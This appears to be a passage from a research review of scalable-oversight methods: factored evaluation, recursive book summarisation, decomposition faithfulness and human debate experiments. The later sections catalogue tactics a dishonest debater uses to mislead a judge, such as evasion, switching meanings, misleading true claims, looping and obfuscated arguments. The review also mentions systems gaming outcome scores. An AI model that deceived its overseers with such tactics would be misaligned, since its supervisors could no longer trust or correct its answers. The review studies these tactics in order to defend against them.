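A sound step can look invalid because its evidence is spread thinly over the text. One review describes the bad days of a character called Ruth, who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger spoil the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence does, so a judge who sees only 200 characters of it has good reason to doubt that conclusion. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections. The 2018 debate paper had already warned about arguments that combine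 many weak pieces of evidence.

People may also be unable to say which parts of a text persuaded them. One researcher who ran debates about a short story found that debaters often did not know why they thought a passage implied something. They were relying on style and word choice, which are hard to quote as evidence.

Missing context can make an unsound step look valid too. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other passages made that fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one of them had finished college, but they were scattered through a review that might run to 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not find a short quotation to correct the impression.

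In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer wanted people to see the politics, and in fact the reviewer wanted them to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice the missing evidence. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation can show that something is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

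For eight of the 21 errors, Ought later decided that the main claim was neither clearly true nor clearly false. Some of the apparent disagreement between judges and experts may therefore reflect badly chosen claims rather than mistakes by the judges. More careful checking beforehand could have removed these claims.

### The proposed repairs

Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations as well as quote. The expert could then state directly that none of the subclaims concern the film's politics. This addresses the most common cause of false acceptances, but it also gives the judge another statement to assess, which may itself be misleading. Ought proposed giving each rebuttal supporting quotations and a rebuttal of its own, which would make the argument larger.

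Later experiments with a different design give some reason for caution. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that people became more accurate when they saw passages that others had selected from the text, but written explanations did not improve their accuracy. Bowman (2022) reported in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that a quick follow-up with counterarguments had not helped either. So for questions about a text, longer or better-chosen quotations may help more than added commentary.

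Larger trees were meant to make each step simpler and leave room for scattered evidence. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually work for a much wider range of claims. But if every claim rests on three others, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). For a sound argument of that size to pass 59% of the time, each step would have to pass about 99.6% of the time. So larger trees help only if smaller steps are far easier to judge, and going from depth 1 to depth 2 gave no clear sign that they are.

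Judges do not need to check a whole tree if someone can find its weakest point. Ought tried this in the earlier game by letting the honest and malicious experts agree on one path to explore and concede the rest of the tree. A depth-5 tree then needs five judgments instead of 121. But the result depends on the honest expert knowing which path leads to the flaw.

Better guidelines and training would help if judges disagreed because they understood the task differently. Ought thought this was partly the case and suggested trying simpler material, such as arguments about arithmetic. That would have been a useful test, because irony or missing context would be unlikely to explain any remaining disagreement. Ought made small changes to the instructions during the experiment, mostly to clarify them, but did not compare judges who had different instructions. Instructions also can't give judges the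 information in passages they aren't allowed to read.

### Why the experiments stopped

Ought tried none of the main repairs. Its January 2020 report describes them as plans for a later round, but Ought had already finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, a software tool that first helped people make forecasts and later helped them review research papers.

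Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives part of the reason. It calls factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate "yet unproven", but predicts that some such method will be necessary if AI systems are to exceed human performance on questions without quick feedback. It also says that human work is too expensive to provide good reasoning on the scale Ought wanted.

In August 2022, answering questions on an online forum, Ought gave a reason that bears more directly on the experiments. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers often could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether they should have simplified the task further. Their findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task, so they were unlikely to apply to a system in real use. With the film reviews, for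 example, the 200-character limit, the ban on explanations and the doubtful claims all contributed to the errors. With Elicit, Ought could choose tasks to suit the tool's users, and it continued to split those tasks into smaller ones, with language models now doing much of the work.

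## Handing the splitting to language models

In Ought's trials, people spent much of their time reading, thinking and writing notes for strangers. A language model does the same work in seconds, so an experimenter can run hundreds of workspaces for a single task. In the experiments below, sometimes a fixed program chose how to split the task, sometimes a human developer did, and sometimes the model itself did. Developers can also give one model the whole task at once. If that works better, they have little reason to use decomposition unless it makes the system easier to supervise.

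### Ought's attempt in 2019

During its experiments with people, Ought also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions. One test used Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that need several look-ups, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. Ought's system broke each question into sub-questions, searched Google for the answers and combined them. It answered about 30% correctly. Ought gave no figure for a system without the splitting, so the result does not show how much the splitting helped.

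Ought also collected estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in a very small species of frog. One way to split this question is to ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of a frog cell, then divide. GPT-2 could learn such splits only from examples in a rigid format, with one line for each quantity and one for the formula, and its steps then matched those of people 15% of the time. Some of the steps that didn't match may still have been reasonable, since there are usually several ways to estimate a quantity. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that training models to decompose might be promising.

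The difficulty of learning to split was partly foreseen. The 2018 paper on amplification left open whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people produce, but did not describe how the model might fail.

### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this difficulty in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) by choosing a task that a short program can split. The program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result. These two steps repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, usually with two more levels above them.

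The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel. Because a passage from the middle of a book makes little sense alone, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. Its workspaces were therefore less isolated than those in Ought's trials.

The labellers who trained the model could do so without reading whole books. For each task, a labeller saw one passage, or one set of summaries from lower in the tree, and either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two the model had written. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as a single task. A second model learned to predict the labellers' choices, and its predictions became the reward for reinforcement learning. Each summary received its own reward, which did not depend on anything higher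 in the tree.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. The labellers sometimes gave human summaries the same scores, but the model's average was well below the human average.

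This is good evidence that people can train a model on a task without doing the whole task themselves. It does not show that splitting produces better summaries than training on whole books, because Wu and colleagues did not compare the two. They estimated that people could have summarized at most 2,000 books with the same amount of human time, and thought that training on whole books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods.

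### Where the book summaries went wrong

The summaries of whole books scored much lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes lower in the tree carried over into the levels above. Labellers could not correct this during training because they judged each summary only against the text directly below it, even if that text was itself a faulty summary. Researchers had foreseen compounding errors before the first trials.

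Some mistakes came from missing context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. This problem had been partly foreseen, as had the loss of context when people handed work over to each other.

Other information was lost because no single passage made it seem important. For example, growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Labellers complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. The 2018 debate paper had warned of much the same problem with arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence.

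It helps to tell the model what the summary is for. Wu and colleagues checked whether the model's top-level summaries answered 100 questions about books and films. They judged that ordinary summaries clearly answered 10 of them. Including the question at every step of the tree raised the number to 29, but it required running the whole tree again for each question.

Training on the upper levels was also harder than expected. A model trained on the whole tree did no better than one trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary, and further training on the whole tree made the largest model worse. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline and did not rule out a bug. Labellers agreed less often when they worked from less coherent summaries, which may have contributed, since poor work at lower levels would then weaken the feedback meant to correct the levels above.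 The model also kept receiving inputs unlike those it had trained on, because each round of training changed the summaries it passed upwards. The 2018 amplification paper partly anticipated these problems, in that it required the training questions to cover everything the model would be asked, but it did not mention that bad sub-answers would make human feedback less reliable.

A worker that sees only one passage may also know the rest of the book from its original training. When Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name that no longer appeared in the text. Such knowledge can make a decomposition look more successful than it is, and a supervisor can't trace the resulting statements back to the passage. This problem is on none of the 2018 lists, so it counts as found in practice.

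### Supervising process instead of outcomes

If splitting a task makes the result worse, there must be another reason to do it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that splitting lets people supervise a system's process instead of its outcomes. Developers judge whether each step is sensible, rather than adjusting every part of the system to improve a score for the final result. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had launched a series of similar telescopes to see which ones worked.

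Ought prefers process supervision for much the same reasons that were originally given for both schemes. Outcomes may arrive too late to learn from, and a capable system may get a good score without doing good work. If people approve each step because they understand it, there is no overall score for the system to game.

Handing the splitting to language models mostly shifts the difficulty to judging the steps, which people still have to do. In Ought's own experiments, people often disagreed about steps only a few lines long. A developer might also do better to spend the same effort improving how it measures outcomes. Ought's argument is strongest for tasks where nobody can observe the outcome in time.

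Wu and colleagues' book summariser is partly process-based by this definition. No reward passes between the steps, so each summary keeps a purpose that a person can check. Rewarding the whole tree for the quality of the final summary might have improved the result, but the intermediate summaries could then have turned into whatever text most helped the model at the next step.

Ought expected developers to face strong pressure to make this trade. Someone with a working decomposition can almost always improve a given score by training all the parts together, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings. *The spectrum* also notes that systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, so the difficulty of competing with such systems was foreseen by 2022 at the latest.

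### Repairing a decomposition one step at a time

Ought responded by making decompositions easier to improve. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that Ought used while developing Elicit, its research tool. A developer runs the system on papers for which the right answers are known, finds the step that caused each failure, and then splits that step further or changes it another way. To help with this, Ought built a program that shows the input and output of every step.

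The team tried the procedure on medical trials and on QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing. On papers kept aside for testing, accuracy improved on every task:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describing the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identifying the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Identifying the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
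| Describing how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering QASPER questions | 38% | 69% |

The system in the "before" column already split the task in two, first picking the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it. So the table compares an early decomposition with an improved one, and some of the improvements had little to do with splitting. On QASPER, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding worked examples to the instructions raised it to 69%.

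For the placebo tasks, Reppert and colleagues also tried putting the paper straight into the model's prompt. The model scored 69% on deciding whether there was a placebo and 30% on describing it, both much worse than the final decomposition, though the description test had only 20 items. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, almost as high as the decomposition, but only 10% on the second.

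The procedure was good for tracing failures to a particular step, which isn't possible when a system produces its answer in one step. When the original system wrongly reported that a paper didn't mention whether participants kept to the treatment, it was always because it had picked the wrong paragraph. Giving it the right paragraphs raised accuracy on that task from 53% to 77%.

Predicting which splits would help was harder. For the placebo question, the team wrote a split that followed its own reasoning, listing the groups in the trial and then checking whether any received a placebo. This added almost nothing, because whenever the system found a likely placebo group, it also decided that the participants might have known which group they were in, and so gave no clear answer. Nearly all the improvement came from asking about each paragraph separately and combining the answers. Ought had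 partly foreseen this difficulty in 2018, when it noted that people can't always put into words how they reach a judgement.

Reppert and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell that their split had failed. They used outcomes to decide which process to keep, although they did not train the system on them. On a task that nobody can check, developers would have to notice from the steps alone that a sensible-looking split was not working. The team did not test whether developers could do this.

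They also expected their advantage to be temporary. They predicted that without better tools for building decompositions, outcome-based training would eventually "crush" process supervision on performance.

### What isolation gains and what it costs

Splitting can help a supervisor only if the steps the model writes down are the ones that lead to its answer. Earlier studies had found that they often are not when a model reasons in a single pass, known as a chain of thought. A user's hint could change the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning, and the answer often stayed the same when experimenters cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

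*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting questions would help, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections and a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In one method, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single pass. In another, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context that did not contain the original question.

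For example, one question is whether two bands have the same number of members. If the user hints that the answer is yes, a model reasoning in a single pass may change its count of one band's members to match. In factored decomposition, the model sees only a question about the size of one band, without the hint.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
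|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after mistakes were added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading influence | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts made the model much less vulnerable to misleading hints, but lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points. When the model wrote sub-questions in one context, the hints did more damage than with an ordinary chain of thought. The protection therefore seems to come from hiding the original question, but hiding it can also remove information the model needs.

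Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran into a problem familiar from the human trials. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, so they had to revise their examples to prevent this. The loss of accuracy and the unclear sub-questions count as half foreseen, like the lost context in the book summaries.

An answer that depends on the written steps is easier to check, but one bad step can also spoil it more easily. Even with separate contexts, adding mistakes to the reasoning left about two-thirds of the answers unchanged. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer, but the model can also ignore sub-answers when it combines them. A supervisor who checked every step therefore still could not be sure that those steps produced the answer.

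### Long contexts and trained reasoning

The comparison between splitting a task and giving it whole to one model has changed a great deal since these experiments. Wu and colleagues split an average book into 200 passages of 600 tokens, for a total of about 120,000, almost 60 times what their model could take in. Several models released since 2024 accept a million tokens, so they can read the whole book at once. A model that did this could see that the request for a character's hand was about a dance.

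This also weakens the case from Ought's work on research papers, since Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Their results do not show how these decompositions would compare with a current model that reads the whole paper. Such a model may still miss scattered details, so checking each paragraph could still help even when the paper fits in the prompt.

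Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and these models can break up a problem themselves without separate workspaces. Earlier models needed more help. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding that models failed about 40% of the questions for which they could answer every sub-question, and that prompting them to ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed the gap. If training teaches a model to do this unprompted, external decomposition adds less. The 4.2-point drop that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured comes from an older model and may now be larger or smaller.

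For oversight, trained reasoning does not replace separate workspaces, because it all takes place in one context, where a misleading hint can affect every step. And if the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours whatever reasoning scores well, whether or not a person can follow it. Ought described this pressure in 2022. A decomposed system may still be worth using if it is slightly less accurate but much easier to check. How much accuracy developers would give up is partly a commercial question.

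### Removing the decomposition from a phone agent

Decomposition can still improve performance on long tasks. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured its effect by removing it from a system that the company Minitap built to operate Android phones. The system divides its work among five agents, each of which calls a language model. One plans the task, one tracks progress, one records the state of the phone, one decides what to do next, and one turns decisions into actions such as taps and typing.

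The team ran 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary phone apps, twice each. The full system succeeded in 79.4% of runs. With a single agent instead of five, success fell to 53.3%, a loss of 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). A component that detects repeated actions was also inactive in the single-agent version, but that probably explains little of the loss, because removing only this component from the full system made no significant difference.

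On a second benchmark, made up of short interactions with simple web pages, decomposition did not help. The single agent succeeded in 78.2% of runs and the full system in 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system cost 63 cents per task and the single agent 38 cents.

It is not clear why decomposition helped so much on the longer tasks. Favreau and colleagues wanted each agent to have only the information it needed, so that it would not lose track of the task or act on an outdated screen. But only 12 of the 105 failures they classified from a simpler single-agent system were of this kind. They were also testing their own company's product, which they had designed around five agents.

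Several multi-part systems also have higher publicly reported scores on AndroidWorld (100%) than the best single model (80.2%). This gap can't be attributed to decomposition, because the systems use different underlying models and developers report their own scores.

The phone study measured the agents' capability and did not test whether a person could supervise five agents more easily than one. The agents were also not isolated from each other, since the agent that decided what to do saw a record of what the others had thought and done.

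One of its results, however, is awkward for factored cognition. Success hardly changed when the team used a much weaker model for every agent except the deciding one, but fell to 10.0% when the team replaced the deciding agent's model. Splitting the work had left most of the difficulty in one piece. Yudkowsky's 2018 objection that some thinking may not divide into small parts anticipated this only in general terms. A supervisor of such a system would still have to judge the decisions of its strongest model.

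## Writing rules that stop a dishonest debater from evading

Debate is meant to help a judge evaluate the work of someone more capable. In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing how well people could play it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the judge's problem to that of a layperson hiring a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones. Rules that reward honesty in a human expert might also work for training a model. If nobody can find such rules for people, training a model with superhuman expertise will probably be difficult too.

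The team worked on the debate rules through the second half of 2019 and into 2020. They repeatedly ran a debate, saw which tactics worked for the dishonest debater, and changed the rules to stop those tactics.

### Physics questions and lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same. The team had also tried questions about texts the judges couldn't see, but preferred physics because it forced them to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

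Good questions were hard to find because smart judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to know the answer and understand why it was right. A puzzle about slinkies didn't qualify because the team knew from videos what happens but nobody could explain why. For some other puzzles, the team tried arguing for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it. The team later added a "question-definer", who ruled on what the question meant without seeing the debate or the official answer.

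Researchers and paid contractors played the debaters. In each debate, one defended the correct answer honestly and the other had to defend a clearly worse answer. In August 2020, Barnes asked in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. She offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, but mentioned prizes for dishonest wins only as a possible later step. Irving and Askell had warned in 2019 that people may be bad at lying, so honest wins in these debates are weak evidence that the protocol works. Dishonest wins are stronger evidence that it fails, because a model trained to win would probably lie at least as well as a person.

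The team first planned to show transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with how they did with no help and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

The team therefore replaced the baselines with a target that judges pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. A small improvement over a baseline would not show that honesty has the systematic advantage the theory predicts, and a high target is quicker to test. The team later went back to online workers but accepted only those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

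The team published examples of the dishonest tactics but no win rates, so the evidence that the new rules worked is mostly the team's own impression. In April 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing.

### Changing the subject

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. A dishonest debater could avoid a difficult question by ignoring it or pretending not to understand it. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered, and both sides often repeated their most persuasive points.

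The original rules did not require debaters to address the previous statement when they replied. Barnes told Filan that a more attentive judge would not be enough to solve this. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

The team turned to recursive debate. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, in 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge uses earlier rounds only for context and assumes that one of the debaters is perfectly honest, so a single exposed lie decides the debate.

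In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and his co-authors partly foresaw evasion. They said that a debater who switches arguments should lose, and warned that judges might keep believing a debater even after one of that debater's points had been refuted. They did not describe how a debater could avoid committing to a definite position in the first place.

The new rules also made the debaters write at the same time, in case going first or last was an advantage. The 2018 paper had already suggested this remedy for the same problem.

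### One phrase with two meanings

Once dishonest debaters had to defend narrow claims, they began to exploit the wording. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one argued that the iceberg floats lower once the air has escaped, so it displaces more water and makes the water spill over.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, because more of the ice is now under water. But water has also filled the space that the air took up, so total displacement has not changed and nothing spills. The dishonest debater can switch between meanings, using "the iceberg" for the ice alone when the honest debater denies that displacement increases, and for the ice and air together when the honest debater denies that the water spills over.

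The argument has the form "X is true, and X implies Y", but X can be read in two ways. On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y, and on the other, X implies Y but is false. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

Structured rounds make it easier for a dishonest debater to switch between meanings of a term, because the judge concentrates on one small part of the argument, where either meaning may seem natural. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably in 250 characters. The judge also can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters don't have room to define every term either.

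*AI safety via debate* partly anticipated this failure by showing that a lie is harder to defeat when it can adapt to the attack. In its image experiment, with six pixels shown, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74.4% when the lie could change with the line of play. But a digit has only one meaning, and the paper did not cover the case where a debater commits to a sentence and later changes what it means.

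### Cross-examination

The team's answer was to let debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a count of primes. With a few steps filled in, the debate goes like this:

1. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater says that there are eight.
2. The dishonest debater supports the claim by saying that there are five primes up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10, and this becomes the subject of the next round.
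3. The dishonest debater now says that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The system saves a copy of the debater at this moment.
4. Before objecting, the honest debater asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means. The judge does not see this exchange yet.
5. The copy can't tell which claim is about to come under attack. It answers "greater than 5, and at most 10".
6. Only 7 is a prime in that range, so the honest debater objects to the claim that there are two.
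7. The judge reads the claim, the objection and the copy's answer, and rules for the honest debater.

If the copy had said that the range includes 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead, because 5 would then count twice. An ordinary request for clarification may come too late, because by then the dishonest debater may know which claim the honest debater is attacking and can choose the meaning that protects it.

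The copy could also give different answers at different times, so the rules let a debater ask fresh copies the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. Two contradictory answers reveal the dishonesty.

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impossible because the debate could go in too many directions. Questioning an earlier copy of the debater has much the same effect, but the copy only has to answer the questions someone asks.

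Cross-examination also strengthens the 2018 theorem. With it, debate can in theory settle any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE and is widely believed to be larger. Suppose a calculation uses more memory than the whole transcript could record. Without cross-examination, a debater who lies about the result can describe the intermediate states only vaguely, and may be able to interpret them in a way that protects whichever half of the calculation is under attack.

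With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate about any single bit of any state. The copy's most common answers form a complete record of the calculation, and the honest debater can follow that record to one wrong step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater later gives a different value for one of those bits, the honest debater asks the early copy about it repeatedly. Each answer has a better than even chance of matching the record, so the chance that ten answers all differ from it is less than one in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). As in 2018, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

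### True claims that mislead

A dishonest debater can also mislead without saying anything false. For example, the debater could truthfully say that ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, and that most of a floating ice cube is below the surface. These claims suggest that the water level falls as the ice melts, because they leave out the tip of the ice cube, which also melts and exactly makes up the difference.

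If the next round has to be about one of the claims, the honest debater has nothing to attack. Barnes and colleagues also noticed that honest debaters did worse when the other side's breakdown of the problem dominated the debate and they could only criticise it. This is one reason the team had both sides make a positive case.

The early 2020 rules already allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument. By December, according to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, every round also included the question of which answer is better given what the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and talk about the tip of the ice cube. In Ought's film-review experiment, the second expert didn't have this option because they could only quote from the review.

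The judge still has to see why the claims don't support the conclusion, which may be as hard as the original question. If so, the debaters have to break down that problem as well.

The 2018 paper partly anticipated this failure. It suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour when the other side exposed it, but did not explain how a set of true claims could mislead, or how a debate that focuses on one claim at a time would deal with this.

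### Judging which answer is better

Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The standard example is "The king of France is bald", since France has no king. Similarly, a person in a chair is still relative to the room but moving very fast relative to the sun. If the judge has to rule on whether such a claim is true, the debate can turn into an argument about definitions.

The team changed the task so that each debater answers a question and the judge decides which answer is better. A debater who is unsure can then say so, and can still win by showing that the opponent's confidence is unjustified.

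But which answer is "better" depends on what the answer is for. Barnes told Filan that judging this quickly brings in the judge's ethics, because a debater can argue that choosing a particular answer would have good consequences. She had heard of a similar case in policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities, where one team argued that a ruling in its favour would benefit students by making policy debate seem more fun. Rules could forbid such arguments, but Barnes did not think they should, because people will also want to ask AI systems what they ought to do.

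Claims without a clear truth value turned out to be a difficulty in practice. The 2018 and 2019 lists of worries about debate do not mention them, although philosophers had long argued about examples such as "The present king of France is bald."

### Choosing the next dispute

In a recursive debate, someone has to choose which objection to pursue. In early 2020 the team gave this choice to the dishonest debater, to make the test as hard as possible for the honest side. Another option was to let a randomly picked debater choose each time, but then a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they were picked, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could settle.

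The team's solution was to make a debater give up a small part of their score to pick the next dispute. If both debaters are willing to do this, one is chosen at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because exposing the mistake earns them back. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points with each choice and never finds a mistake.

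The 2018 paper partly anticipated looping. It warned that debates might not settle because each new statement might change the judge's mind, but not that a debater might deliberately keep a debate from ending.

The scoring also needed to change when debaters gave probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest estimate is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98 times in 100. Scoring that only counts wins therefore rewards the dishonest debater for exaggerating.

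The team therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two, for a net loss of about 8.6 points. Irving and his co-authors had already pointed out that a debater who cares only about winning may make moves that lower the expected score, and had suggested graded scores to discourage them.

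### What cross-examination requires

Experimenters can't save an earlier copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the point where the disputed term first came up. The opponent commits to a meaning, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a debater who is losing could keep going back.

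The other substitute uses teams of two. A debater's partner waits outside, sees the debate only up to the disputed statement, and says what it meant. In the early 2020 version, the challenger's partner then had to guess which of two answers came from the person outside, and the challenger's team won the debate if the guess was correct. The researchers had not tested this version, and a reader soon pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expected to lose could improve its chances by making a baseless challenge.

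Copying a debater is easy when the debater is a language model. The system can rerun the model on the transcript up to the relevant statement, along with any private notes the model had written by then. The system must also keep the copies from communicating.

It is harder to ensure that the honest debater knows what to ask. The theoretical argument assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers because both are copies of the same model. Another reader objected that identical copies can still know different things if each spends its effort on its own side of the case. A member of the team replied that the debaters could share their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, but acknowledged some uncertainty about such details. The 2018 paper had suggested the same kind of sharing to make lies easier to discover.

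Barnes and colleagues also worried about the incentives of a dishonest debater, which has to give answers that its opponent can't predict but that agree with those of its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one. Any method teammates could use to coordinate would also let their opponents predict the move. They thought that such a game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

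### Whether more analysis would have found these failures

Which failures appeared first depended partly on how easy they were to exploit. In free text, a dishonest debater could just avoid the question and had less need for subtler tactics. Structured rounds made evasion harder, and ambiguity became a bigger problem. After the team added cross-examination, dishonest debaters turned to long arguments with a flaw that neither debater could find. No change to the rules fixed this problem. Barnes and Christiano say that such arguments are less obviously useful in free debate, where a dishonest debater already has many other tactics.

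A tactic may be absent under loose rules only because debaters don't need it yet. Cross-examination may also have weaknesses that debaters haven't yet needed to exploit. Barnes and colleagues thought some combination of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it.

More analysis would probably have found some of the failures earlier. The motte-and-bailey fallacy was already well known. The prime-counting example in the 2018 paper avoids the ambiguity of "between" by using half-open intervals, which include one end of a range but not the other. Someone who tried to cheat at that game in plain English might well have noticed the ambiguity. Experience of competitive debate could also help. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, warned the team that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, because this was a known problem in policy debate.

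But analysis could not have shown how much each failure would matter. Irving and Askell had argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments could settle such questions about human reasoning. The early debates support them, since it was not obvious that intelligent judges with an hour to spend would still do badly. The experiments also revealed phrases that looked harmless until someone had a reason to misuse them, such as "the iceberg's displacement".

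Theory was more useful once the team had identified the problem. Cross-examination came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. The 2018 theorem had already shown that debate could not settle problems beyond PSPACE, but the team learned only from the physics debates that this limit could matter in an argument about melting ice.

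## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found

Cross-examination lets an honest debater pin down any detail of an opponent's argument, but the honest debater still has to know which detail is wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a flawed argument in which neither side knows where the flaw is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

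### The physics debates

As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied. They published examples for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each example is a tree of sub-questions whose answers together imply the wrong conclusion. At the early forks it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and the team saw no easy way to find it without looking at every node.

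The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong because they reached the right answer by a different argument. For example, they may know that melting ice leaves the water level unchanged because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. Suppose the opponent argues instead from dozens of claims about pressure and flow around the ice. The honest debater can infer that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. One reader noticed that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

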